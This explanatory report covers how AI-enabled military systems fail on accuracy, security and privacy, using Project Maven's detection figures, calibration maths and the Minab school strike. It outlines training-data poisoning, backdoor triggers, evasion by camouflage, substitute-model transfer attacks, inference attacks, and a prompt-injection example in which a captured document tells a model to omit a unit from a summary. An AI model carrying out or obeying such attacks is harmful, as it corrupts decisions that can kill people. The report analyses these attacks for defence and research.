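# How AI-enabled military systems fail on privacy, security and accuracy, and what research would reduce the failures

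## AI in military systems and the three kinds of failure

An AI-enabled military application is a military system in which a machine-learned model does part of the sensing, analysis, recommending or acting. A machine-learned model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in aerial photographs, rank targets, draft intelligence reports, share battlefield data and steer uncrewed boats and aircraft. The US Department of Defense had 378 uses of AI on its list in February 2026, according to department officials cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

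AI-enabled military systems fail in three ways. An accuracy failure is a wrong output caused by the model, its data or the conditions of use, without enemy interference. A security failure is a wrong or blocked output, or a loss of control over a system, that someone caused deliberately. A privacy failure is the disclosure of personal, sensitive or classified information to someone not entitled to it. A 2023 US law ordered a study of military AI under the same three headings. Each kind of failure needs different remedies. If a detector misses tanks in snow, training it on photographs of tanks in snow may fix the problem. That training does little against an enemy who studies the detector and repaints his tanks to evade it, and it does not stop unauthorized people from opening a shared folder.

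### What armed forces use the models for

The best-known military use of AI is image recognition. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that military commands can locate them and analysts can look first at anything unusual.

Militaries also use AI for decision support and targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one interface, where users identify targets, weigh options and follow the results. Defense officials credit it with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. They also say that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. More than 100,000 personnel use it, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel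 use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief roughly estimated that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Having one system is convenient for users, but a fault in it now affects people who once had several separate tools to compare.

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and can then draft, summarise and answer questions. The Pentagon's portal for such assistants, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). These models have two faults, hallucination and prompt injection. A hallucination is a fluent statement that the model's sources do not support. For example, a summary of five intercepted messages may mention a sixth event, worded as confidently as the rest. In prompt injection,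 someone places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. A captured document could contain a line telling the model to leave one unit out of any summary.

Data-sharing networks carry positions, sensor readings and orders between units, and AI models increasingly process this data. The privacy question is who can see what on these networks. The US Army's main new network effort is Next Generation Command and Control, and GAO has examined how well the Army assessed its ability to extend it across the whole service.

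A model's output can directly control how an uncrewed vehicle moves. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a summary of the GAO document by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, mentions target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed boats and a Special Operations Command project, CHAOS, that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together.

### One model from collection to update

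In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point show how an enemy could attack a hypothetical detector of enemy armoured vehicles at each stage of its life. Ordinary errors and leaks can occur at the same stages.

Work on the detector begins with photographs of every vehicle of interest, taken from many angles, in varying light, and in infrared as well as daylight. If all the photographs were taken in summer, the detector will not have been trained on snow when it is used in the field. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and it can happen without any enemy action. Training also requires so many pictures that analysts cannot check each one, which makes data poisoning possible. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained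 model misbehaves. In the West Point example, an army paints a red star on the vehicles it expects its rival to photograph, and the rival's detector learns to associate red stars with armoured vehicles. When war comes, the army removes the stars from its tanks and paints them on civilian vehicles. The photographs are also worth stealing, since they may include classified images or the faces of bystanders.

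Next, people mark the vehicles in each picture and name their types. A tired labeller may call a self-propelled gun a tank, and the model then learns from the wrong label. If a contractor does the labelling, more people see the pictures, and one of them could alter labels on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates only the examples and has no control over the labels, so an audit of the labels might not reveal the attack.

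During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to shrink the gap between the model's answers and the labels. The model can use any pattern in the data that shrinks this gap. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on sand, the model learns to treat sand as evidence of a tank, even though nobody intended it to. An attacker can exploit this to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain patch on a turret. Usually the attacker plants the trigger in the training data and shows it again when the system is in use. Vassilev and colleagues add that a backdoor can also come in through the source code, particularly when someone else trains the model. A detector with a backdoor may perform normally in tests that don't include the trigger.

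Before installing the model, a military should put it through test and evaluation, the formal trials that determine whether a system works and is fit to field. A red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, may take part. Testers also need to check calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model marks detections at 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten are correct. Operators use these confidence scores to decide which detections to look at again, so a model that overstates its confidence misleads them even if it ranks objects in the right order. Installation creates further risks. A different lens or a poor video link changes the images the model receives. A supplier could deliver a tampered copy, and an enemy who captures the drone may get the model with it.

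Once the detector is in use, the enemy can try evasion, which means changing what a sensor or model receives so that the model makes a mistake. Starck and colleagues suggest that woodland camouflage paint could hide tanks from a detector trained on tanks in desert camouflage. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers altered the colours of a panda photograph too slightly for the eye to notice, and the model identified it as a gibbon with very high confidence. Good calibration on ordinary pictures therefore does not guarantee good calibration on pictures that an enemy has chosen.

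Operating the detector also leaks information. An enemy could send different vehicles past it, watch which ones draw a response, and work out what it classifies as a threat. A related method, the inference attack, estimates whether a particular picture was in the training data. If the picture shows a secret weapon, the weapon's owner can infer from a positive result that the weapon is no longer secret.

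Operators can also contribute to failures through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This lets a model's mistake pass into a commander's decision. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that troops have to know a system's limits and recognise when delegating a decision to it may be inappropriate.

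Updating repeats the cycle with new pictures from the field, which bring the model closer to current conditions. These pictures include the enemy's decoys and painted vehicles, so a careless update lets the enemy supply part of the next training set. An update can also make the model worse at recognizing vehicles that the old version handled well, and a team that does not repeat its tests will not notice. Monitoring should catch this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO asked officials from ten Pentagon AI projects whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment, and three did not know. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain that answer.

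### Counting right and wrong detections

A detector can raise an alarm over the wrong object or miss the right one. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the objects it is looking for that it finds. For example, if a drone films 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them armoured, the recall of an armoured-vehicle detector is the share of those 50 that it finds.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
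|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 40 (right) | 10 (missed) |
| Civilian vehicle | 20 (false alarm) | 930 (right) |

Of the 60 alarms, 40 were correct, so precision is 67 per cent. The detector found 40 of the 50 armoured vehicles, so recall is 80 per cent. It classified 970 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 97 per cent accuracy, even though one alarm in three was for a civilian vehicle. If operators lower the confidence required for an alarm, the detector will usually find more of the armoured vehicles but also flag more civilian ones.

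Precision also depends on how common targets are where the detector flies. If it moves to a district where only 5 vehicles in 1,000 are armoured and its error rates stay the same, it finds 4 of the 5 and raises about 21 false alarms. Recall is still 80 per cent, but precision falls to 16 per cent, with no change to the model and no enemy interference. A good precision figure from a test range full of targets is therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision in a town with very few.

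### How one failure leads to another

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by whether they occur in training or deployment, and then by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown keeps users from getting timely service. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. Availability breakdowns and integrity violations are security failures, and privacy compromises are privacy failures, but NIST's categories do not completely match the three kinds of failure. NIST leaves out ordinary inaccuracy because no attacker causes it, and leaves conventional hacking of the computers that run the model to other taxonomies. A single wrong access setting can also cause a privacy failure without an attacker.

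The taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Theft is one way for a black-box attacker to learn more about the model.

Suppose an enemy steals the pictures used to train the armoured-vehicle detector. So far this is only a privacy failure, because the theft hasn't caused any wrong outputs. But the enemy can see from the pictures that nearly every tank wore desert paint. He can also use them to train a substitute model, test paint schemes against it, and use in the field only those that fool it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attack that succeeds against a substitute can also work against the target, apparently because different models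 draw similar boundaries between classes. The enemy may therefore never need access to the real detector before his repainted column drives past it without triggering an alarm, which is a security failure.

The operators see only that the detector missed a column of tanks, if they learn of it at all, and may well record an accuracy failure. They would be right if the enemy had repainted the tanks for winter without considering the detector, but not if the enemy had used a stolen copy of the detector to find a paint scheme it misses. The wrong output is the same in both cases. Training the detector on more pictures of tanks in the new paint would help with the winter repainting, but an enemy with a stolen copy could test another scheme.

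### What sets military use apart

Civilian AI systems also face adversaries, mostly fraudsters, but the contest between armed forces may be harder to end. CSET warns that the United States and its rivals could enter an interminable battle to protect their own AI and attack the other side's. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. Adversarial training, one of the more durable defences, adds manipulated examples with correct labels to the training data. It usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, so an army may have to accept worse performance on those to get better performance on manipulated ones.

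Attackers also don't need much mathematics. The same paper describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Soldiers could use paint and netting in a similar way.

Training data are scarce because an army cannot photograph its enemy's newest vehicle as freely as a carmaker can film streets, and the enemy will hide or disguise it. Some of the best pictures are classified. Training on them may improve the detector, but an inference attack could then extract classified information from the model. Starck and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that commanders must decide, with no technical fix. Secrecy also means that outside researchers, who find many of the flaws in commercial models, seldom get to examine military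 ones.

Jamming, distance or damage can cut communications. A vehicle that has lost its link must rely on its onboard model, which may be an old version, without outside help. According to GAO, as cited in Report, the Marine Corps is testing software agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with command and so cannot get a second opinion from headquarters.

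Errors in these systems can kill people. In a December 2025 opinion piece for The Forge, an Australian defence site, Shaza Arif lists misdirected strikes, fire on one's own side, and escalation that neither government intended. The piece brings no new data, but she is right that a human check, one of the main safeguards, takes away some of the speed for which the military bought the system. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Many teams work at once, so this average does not show how long anyone looked at any one target, but it can be used to estimate how many people an army would need to spend an hour checking each one.

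### Why these cases, and what the public cannot see

The nine cases below cover the five uses and all three kinds of failure. Most are American because the United States has the fullest public record, largely thanks to congressional auditors and a specialist press. The selection therefore doesn't show which countries' systems fail more often.

Even the American public record is thin, because test results are often classified and incidents often reach the public through unnamed officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that in November 2026 reporters could not get the Pentagon to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. The only source for the previous director's departure was anonymous. The Pentagon's AI office had just been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order told federal agencies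 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the new name marks no technical advance. The office's redesigned website listed only two of its leaders.

The GAO survey, which KJZZ calls a rare look inside, covers ten of several hundred projects. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This count does not measure how serious the risks were or how often they led to harm.

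Official claims of success need the same care. The figure of 2,000 targets measures pace. Outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision or recall without knowing how many of those targets were wrong and how many it missed. Published laboratory experiments do give such counts, but seldom for the models that armies use. Anonymous accounts describe real incidents, but a source may know what was hit and still be mistaken about why. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell an accuracy failure from a security failure.

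## Project Maven: recognising objects in conditions the model was not trained for

Project Maven was started to analyse drone video that nobody had time to watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a good deal. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, wanted software to pick out the objects in the footage. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the resulting program put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, who approved Project Maven in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

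The software's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, received it before the end of that year and soon disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they did so because the marks on the screen flickered on and off and the software picked up so many things that it distracted the analysts. It also labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the following year it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book.

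### How a detector turns pixels into a labelled box

The detector receives a video frame as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. It passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and the later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or a long tube. The detector then calculates where the edges of many candidate rectangles should lie, and gives each rectangle a raw score for every class of object on its list, plus one for "background".

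Many detectors convert the raw scores into percentages with a formula called the softmax. With three classes and raw scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the confidence in the first class is

e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

where e is about 2.718. Say a patch of the picture scores 5 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "background". The confidence in "launcher" comes out at 94 per cent. The software then discards every box below a threshold that someone has chosen, merges boxes that overlap, and draws the rest on the screen.

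The boxes flickered in Somalia because the early Maven software assessed each still of the video separately. If the threshold is 50 per cent and a truck scores 52 in one still, 47 in the next and 53 in the third, its box blinks although nothing on the ground has changed. The project sent someone who understood drone analysts' work, who sat with the operators, persuaded them to try again and helped them tune the display. The shape of the mark also mattered, because a solid blob could cover a weapon on a person's shoulder where an open box would not. During a live raid, the software then marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Kraus notes that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

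### The published accuracy figures

The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The figures come without a definition of "accuracy", so it is unclear whether the other 40 per cent were objects that Maven missed, objects that it mislabelled, or false alarms.

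The human figure is also uncertain. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff struggled to test their algorithms partly because they had no baseline for human performance, though that account and the human figure may concern different years. Even so, the 24-point gap between people and software means little unless both looked at the same pictures under the same time pressure.

Older claims also conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven was about 80 per cent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and building types one week into combat trials in the Middle East. In much the same period, more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true if the 80 per cent figure is recall and the Somalia figure reflects precision.

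Comparisons between regions are more informative because the models came from one project. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Early in the war in Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms there could not recognise tanks, distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, or pick out objects in snow.

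More recent official figures mostly measure speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in May 2025 that during an exercise one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). He has also said that analysts sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with Maven's help (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*) and that the delay in producing detections improved by 80 per cent in a year (The Cipher Brief, *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*). All three measures could improve even if the models got worse at recognising tanks. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists,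 as one of Maven's objectives, models that "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figure for their accuracy.

Shelby Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, thinks the technology is ready and institutions are holding it back. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls computer vision mature for detecting changes against a known baseline and for tracking objects over time. Manson thought in 2026 that accuracy on Chinese ships was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous collection of data. These views conflict less than they first appear to, because noticing a new object in a car park is easier than identifying it. Pierson herself distinguishes recognising a tank from telling a T-72 from a T-90, which targeting may require. She warns that, for this finer task, models trained on a fixed set of pictures can go out of date quickly as enemies modify their equipment.

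Maven's suppliers have retrained its models many times, so the 60 per cent figure is probably out of date. The drops in accuracy between Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine are more likely to recur, because the next war may also start somewhere the training data does not cover.

### Why accuracy falls while confidence stays high

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program that was not part of Maven. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the news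 site Defense One's report of his remarks. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show which change reduced accuracy the most.

Changes in viewing angle, sensor or resolution could each have caused some of the failures. Seen from the side, a missile on its launcher is a long tube above a row of wheels. Seen from above, it is a thin strip on a wider one, with the wheels hidden, so the patterns the model learned for wheels no longer help. A different sensor changes the pixel values even when the scene stays the same. An infrared camera records heat, so a truck with a warm engine stands out, while a cold one may blend into the road. Resolution changes how much detail the model receives. A seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long if each pixel spans 10 centimetres of ground, but only 14 if each spans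 50 centimetres.

Weather and region also change how images look. Fog reduces contrast and blurs edges, while snow covers outlines and replaces the background. Jungle images lack the sand that a model trained on desert images may rely on.

Camouflage breaks up an object's edges and hides parts of it, so it can hinder a model even when soldiers meant it only to fool human eyes. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all still camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His figure of less than half is one manufacturer's estimate, with no published count to support it. It concerns missed targets, so it does not directly confirm the Pentagon's 60 per cent figure, but it is consistent with what Maven's staff found in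 Ukraine, where the models also missed objects.

The confidence score often does not fall when accuracy does, partly because of the softmax. Suppose fog weakens every pattern in the earlier example, so that the raw scores fall from 5, 2 and 1 to 4, 1 and 0. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which have not changed, so the confidence in "launcher" is still 94 per cent even though the picture now matches every label less well.

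The percentages must also add up to 100 across the listed classes, so an object that is not on the list, such as a new type of crane, has to count as a launcher, a truck or background. The background class helps only if the new background resembles those in the training pictures. Training makes the problem worse because it usually keeps pushing the scores apart after the model already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly. Wider gaps still reduce the measured error, and they produce percentages close to 100.

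If the program's confidence in the Air Force test was typically 90 per cent, an operator looking at 100 of its answers would have expected about 10 mistakes but got about 75. Hiding answers with confidence below 80 per cent would probably have removed few of those mistakes. Pierson writes that the intelligence agencies have limited doctrine for handling confidence scores, and that analysts therefore fall back on checking by hand.

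### What lower accuracy does to a search

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. In conditions like those in its training images, the detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. In unfamiliar conditions, it finds 50 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. These rates are invented, but Maven's performance dropped more than this in both the Philippines and Ukraine.

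| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False alarms | 495 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Total alarms | 585 | 1,040 |
| Precision | 15 per cent | 5 per cent |

Even in familiar conditions, 85 alarms in 100 are wrong, because launchers are so rare. If b is the base rate (the share of launchers among all the vehicles), r the recall and f the share of other vehicles that set off an alarm, then

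precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is 1 per cent, there are 99 vehicles that could trigger a false alarm for every one the model should detect. At 90 per cent recall, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. Raising recall to 100 per cent while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent would increase precision only from 15 to 17 per cent.

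Even if a person checked every alarm, many false alarms would get through. This estimate uses the Pentagon's figure of 84 per cent for human analysts and assumes, generously, that it applies equally to launchers and other vehicles and that the analysts' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. In familiar conditions, the analysts would confirm about 76 launchers and about 79 other vehicles as launchers. In unfamiliar conditions, they would confirm 42 launchers and 158 other vehicles, so nearly four in five of the confirmed "launchers" would be something else.

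People who look at the same foggy picture are also likely to make mistakes about the same vehicles, which would make the result worse. Evidence of another kind, such as an intercepted radio signal, helps more than a second look at the same picture. Whitworth made a similar point when he said that telling combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" (Defense One, 2025).

### What a weak detector is still good for

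Supporters of Maven can reply that people miss things too, and that nobody proposes firing at every object the software marks. *Point, click, destroy* gives a good example. Just before an American drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view, having taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is one clip, and the account leaves out how many rocks and bushes the software would have wrongly marked at the same setting. But if the analyst had noticed the shepherd a little later, the faster detection could have saved the man's life.

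The launcher example also supports the reply. If an analyst needs a minute for each vehicle, checking all 10,000 takes 167 hours. Checking the 585 alarms takes less than 10 hours and finds 90 launchers. Even the degraded detector is useful, because its 1,040 alarms take about 17 hours to check and contain 50 launchers, whereas 1,040 vehicles picked at random would contain about 10. Maven's staff made much the same argument to Manson, saying that it was unfair to compare the software with people because it could scan areas too large for any human team and pass on what it found for people to verify.

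The argument holds for a search in which a false alarm wastes a minute. It is weaker when people treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that no launcher is there. In the unfamiliar conditions, 50 of the 8,960 vehicles that set off no alarm are launchers. A commander could lose aircraft by routing them over an area that the software shows as empty.

It also depends on analysts actually checking the output. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace, analysts save time by skipping the check that makes a weak detector tolerable. Pierson draws a comparison with radiology, where she argues software works best when it makes the first pass and a doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. But a radiologist can usually order another scan, while a mobile launcher may have left before the next satellite arrives.

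How much error is tolerable also depends on the location. Some of Manson's sources expect the military to take more risk at sea, where a wrong shot may hit only water, than in a city. This suggests using a detector to direct cameras, not weapons, during its first weeks in a new region.

### Research on unfamiliar inputs and honest confidence

Some researchers are trying to build detectors that warn users when a picture is unlike the training data. Engineers can record the values that a detector's inner layers produce for the training pictures, then measure how far a new picture's values lie from them. They can also train several detectors from different starting points and flag pictures on which the detectors disagree. With either method, someone must choose how much distance or disagreement triggers a warning. If 5 per cent of ordinary pictures trigger needless warnings, operators may learn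 to ignore them.

Over the Philippines, such a monitor might have flagged almost every frame. It would not have found any vehicles, but users would have known not to rely on the detector before they discovered the problem in use. The method can miss errors on images that resemble the training data. A launcher under a tarpaulin on familiar sand, for example, may look much like the ordinary trucks in the training images. Several detectors trained on the same desert video may also agree on the same mistake.

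Other researchers work on calibration. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before applying the softmax. With scores of 5, 2 and 1, a T of 2 lowers the confidence in the top class from 94 to 74 per cent, and a T of 3 lowers it to 61. Engineers choose the T that makes confidence match how often the detector is right on labelled pictures kept out of training. This changes the confidence but not the order of the classes, so the detector makes exactly as many mistakes as before.

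A value of T chosen on desert pictures suits the desert, but in snow the same correction may be far too small, and nobody can tell without some labelled pictures of snow. Choosing T takes far fewer labelled pictures than retraining the whole model, so it is a sensible first step in a new region. With three classes, however, the winning class's score can never fall below 33 per cent, whatever the value of T. This method therefore could not lower a three-class detector's confidence to the 25 per cent that would have matched the Air Force program's accuracy. A monitor that detects unfamiliar pictures would have to withhold the score.

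### New data, made or collected

Neither method teaches a detector to recognise anything new. For that it needs pictures, and Simpson's case suggests they must be of the right kind. Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to film from every angle than pedestrians. Researchers therefore make synthetic data, artificial pictures generated from real ones, which could show a known missile from above, in fog or under snow. NGA says it is exploring synthetic data too, but neither the agency nor Defense One reports a measured gain. A known risk is that a model can learn quirks of the computer graphics instead of what the missile looks like. A fair trial would train two copies of a detector, one with synthetic pictures and one without, and test both on real pictures that were not used to train either.

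Collecting real data is slow, mostly for practical reasons. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's staff wanted to build a submarine detector, they learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Labelling also went badly at first. Manson told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services were inconsistent, and that some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. NGA has since planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million.

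The largest collection Manson describes began in 2023 and covers Chinese vessels. By 2025 an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer. But on a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship. A second lens or training pictures taken through a wet lens might solve this problem, but more pictures of destroyers would not.

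### Retraining during a war

The best public evidence that retraining works comes from Ukraine. After the detection scores fell sharply in 2022, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover. By May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed 267, according to Kraus. The team had started with more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

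How far accuracy recovered is unclear. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre assessed. Even with overnight retraining, the improvement took weeks or months after Russia invaded in late February. Manson points out that the opening days of a war are when an army most needs models that suit the place and the enemy's weapons.

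Cukor argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and build troops' trust, according to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. What happened in Somalia partly supports him, since the display improved only after someone sat beside the operators. But a wrong detection during such a trial can harm troops and civilians, and an army can learn much of the same more safely. It can run a new model on live video without showing the results to anyone who controls weapons, and compare the model's detections with what analysts later establish. It can then put the model into use once the detections are accurate enough.

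Pierson writes that updates are slow because classification rules routinely keep developers from seeing the imagery they need for retraining, and because approval processes freeze a model at the version that passed. Freezing the model has a purpose, since an update can make it worse at tasks the old version did well. Researchers could find out how few new images a useful update needs. They could also build a test that uses a fixed set of old and new images and runs in hours, so that approval could keep pace with retraining.

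### Predicting accuracy before use

All these remedies start after someone has noticed a problem. Carol Kuntz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to be able to predict errors. Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence and War* (June 2025) traces AI errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm or the user's interpretation of the result. All three can contribute to one bad detection. For example, a model trained only on desert images can misidentify an object in other terrain, the softmax can attach a high percentage to the wrong answer, and an operator can read that percentage as the chance that the answer is right.

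Kuntz finds that some individual programmes measure their own accuracy very well, but sees no sign of measures that work across the department. Commanders deciding whether to use an algorithm in a particular battle therefore cannot forecast its effects, including whether its use would comply with the law of war. She relies on the public record, so there may be classified tools she could not describe. She recommends that selected combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, compete with a reorganised Pentagon AI office to build analytical tools. After a few years, the defence secretary would choose the more useful set. Building two sets costs more than building one, but commanders know what conditions they expect to fight in, and the AI office is more likely to know how models fail. CSIS's *Help Wanted* similarly argues that AI experts should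 work closely with specialists in the field where a model will operate.

NGA has begun to develop standard measures through a pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models. It has written formal criteria and a "model card", a fixed format for describing a model, and as of 2025 had accredited two models, including one from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. A buyer can learn from accreditation that a model met certain criteria in a test, but a commander also needs to know how well it will perform at a particular place and time.

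A simple forecast could start from a table of recall and false alarms, measured separately for each combination of weather, angle, sensor and terrain. If a detector finds 90 per cent of launchers in clear weather and 50 per cent in snow, and snow is forecast for three days out of five, a planner can expect it to find about 66 per cent over the five days and can schedule the most important searches for clear days. The hard research problem is forecasting performance for combinations that nobody has measured. For the Air Force program, the table would have had a good score for one missile seen at a slant and a blank for several seen from overhead, and even the blank would have been more useful to an operator than a confidence of 90 per cent.

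## The Minab school strike: outdated records in a fast targeting process

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. This was an accuracy failure rather than a security failure, since nobody has reported enemy interference. Unlike Maven's failures in snow and jungle, it could have happened without software misreading an image.

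Sources differ much more on the total death toll than on the number of children killed. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials at first gave higher totals, including 168 and 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200, with about 120 children.

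Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from unnamed people familiar with a Pentagon inquiry. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the inquiry's preliminary findings held the United States responsible, although President Trump said as late as June that he did not think it was. Investigators submitted their work in April to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news, a Russian regional site summarising an article in The Atlantic.

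### What the Maven Smart System did

A satellite company's technology chief estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the firm's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery with radar, drone video and intelligence reports, is partly meant to handle this volume. Image-recognition models mark objects of interest, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. Planners then prepare strikes by clicking and dragging items within one program. According to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the software can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions.

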